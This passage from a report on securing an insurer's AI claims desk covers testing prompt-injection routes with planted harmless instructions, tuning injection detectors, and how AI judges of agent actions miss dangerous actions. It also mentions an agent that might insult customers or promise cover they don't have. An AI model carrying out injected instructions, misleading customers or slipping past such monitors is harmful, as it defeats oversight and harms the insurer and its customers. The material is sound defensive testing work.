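The insurer has to test the complete claims desk, because its parts can behave differently together than they do alone. It should start with the routes by which hostile text can enter: the chat, uploaded documents, claim files, web pages and the descriptions of outside tools. In a copy of the system with no real money, it can place a harmless instruction in each one, such as a request to refund one cent to a test account. The logs should show which checks ran on that text and the result of each. If no check ran, the insurer needs to change the route so that one does, because adjusting a threshold would have no effect.

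Kannan and colleagues test three things before they release an agent: whether its answers are right, whether it used its tools in the right order, and whether its limits hold under attack. The order is easy to overlook because an intake agent that requests a refund before the records agent has confirmed the policy may still pay the right amount in every test until it handles a claim with no valid policy.

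The insurer also has to confirm that the guardrail it wrote is the one in force. It can compare the saved settings with the intended ones and then send text that should trigger each check. Security recommendations in Microsoft Defender for Cloud point out misconfigurations, but a correct setting on an unused route would pass such a review.

The model that answers may also differ from the one requested. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of test cases and received the older Opus 4.8 for 50 of them. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was a field naming the model that had answered. The insurer should record that field for every call, because a different model can change how an agent behaves and how well a model-based check works.

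The insurer needs its own traffic to choose thresholds. According to Jinno, AWS suggests running test messages or live traffic in log-only mode, then counting the correct decisions, misses and false alarms at several thresholds. On a live claims desk, only the new rule should be in log-only mode, not the whole engine. Someone also has to label the messages, and ordinary traffic may contain too few attacks to measure misses, so the insurer will need to add test attacks.

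It should do this separately for each agent. Alotaibi and Ahmed set one detector's threshold so that it blocked 1% of a collection of general instructions. At that threshold, it blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in their safety benchmark.

Small tests can mislead. If a check raises no false alarms on 300 randomly chosen clean messages, the insurer can be about 95% confident that it flags fewer than 1% of clean messages. If it catches all of 30 test attacks, it could still miss nearly 10% of attacks of that kind, and a real attacker may use methods that differ from all 30.

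The insurer should then make each check fail on purpose, for example by removing its permission to call the detector. AgentCore refuses a call when it can't evaluate a content rule, so one fault could stop all four agents. Refusing is right for refunds, which can wait. Customers at intake need another way to reach the insurer, such as a contact form or a member of staff, and the insurer should test that too.

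Any change to a model, tool, prompt or guardrail needs a new test, even when the change looks like an improvement. As a judge of agent actions, the newer Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of Yang's 560 dangerous actions and raised 4 false alarms on 379 harmless ones. Sonnet 4.6 missed only 21 but raised 76 false alarms. The set-up also mattered. In an earlier run, a model recorded as Sonnet 4.6 missed 38 dangerous actions and raised 6 false alarms. An insurer that upgraded the model behind a check without retesting could let through far more attacks and notice only that fewer customers complained about false alarms.

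Routine maintenance can remove a control. AgentCore's call for updating a gateway replaces the whole configuration, so a developer who leaves out a field deletes that setting. Kannan and colleagues recommend releasing each agent separately and sending a small share of claims, such as 5%, to the new version first, which limits the harm from mistakes that the tests missed.

### Role profiles or one strict profile

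Four profiles may not be worth all this work. Four agents with four checkpoints each give the insurer sixteen places to make a mistake, and forty agents would give it 160. The insurer could instead apply one strict set of content checks to every agent and keep access rights so narrow that a manipulated agent can do little harm.

SudhaS (2026) makes much of the case for narrow access in *Securing Azure AI Agents*, a post on Microsoft's developer blog. SudhaS argues that access rights set the maximum damage an agent can do, and that security controls should assume an attacker has already compromised the prompt. AWS adds that a company can verify gateway rules independently of the agent's code. Yang's measurements also support this approach, since adding a fixed rule to a language-model judge usually helped more than adding another judge. In Shah's tests on cloud logs, narrowing an agent's job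 also prevented far more harm than the content filters did.

Microsoft, by contrast, advises against a single default in its guide to setting up guardrails, because each agent has its own purpose. It says protections should apply where an agent needs them, so that the agent stays usable. In the earlier invented example, ignoring this advice would give the insurer extra false alarms at intake.

Narrow access can resolve much of the conflict between the records and research agents over personal data, which looks like the hardest case for a single profile. If the research agent receives only a postcode, a date and the name of a damaged part, it has no diagnosis to put into a search query, and the shared profile can leave out the personal-data check. This works only while the fields stay fixed. If a developer later adds a free-text field, the intake agent may start sending whole claims through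 it, as many of the agents in *AgentLeak* did.

Access rights don't help when the harm is in what an agent says. The intake agent needs permission to talk to customers, and that permission also lets it insult them, promise cover they don't have or advise them to sue a neighbour. Only a check on the content can catch such messages, and it has to reflect what this particular agent may say.

The insurer should set access rights first, because they limit the loss even when every detector fails. A shared profile can then hold the settings that suit all four agents, with exceptions where the insurer has a specific reason: a stricter injection check for the research agent, a personal-data check on that agent's queries, and rules for what the intake agent may tell the public. The payments agent hardly needs a content profile, because it never reads free text. A company whose agents mostly give advice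 would gain less from access rights and more from separate profiles, because nearly all its risk would come from what the agents say.
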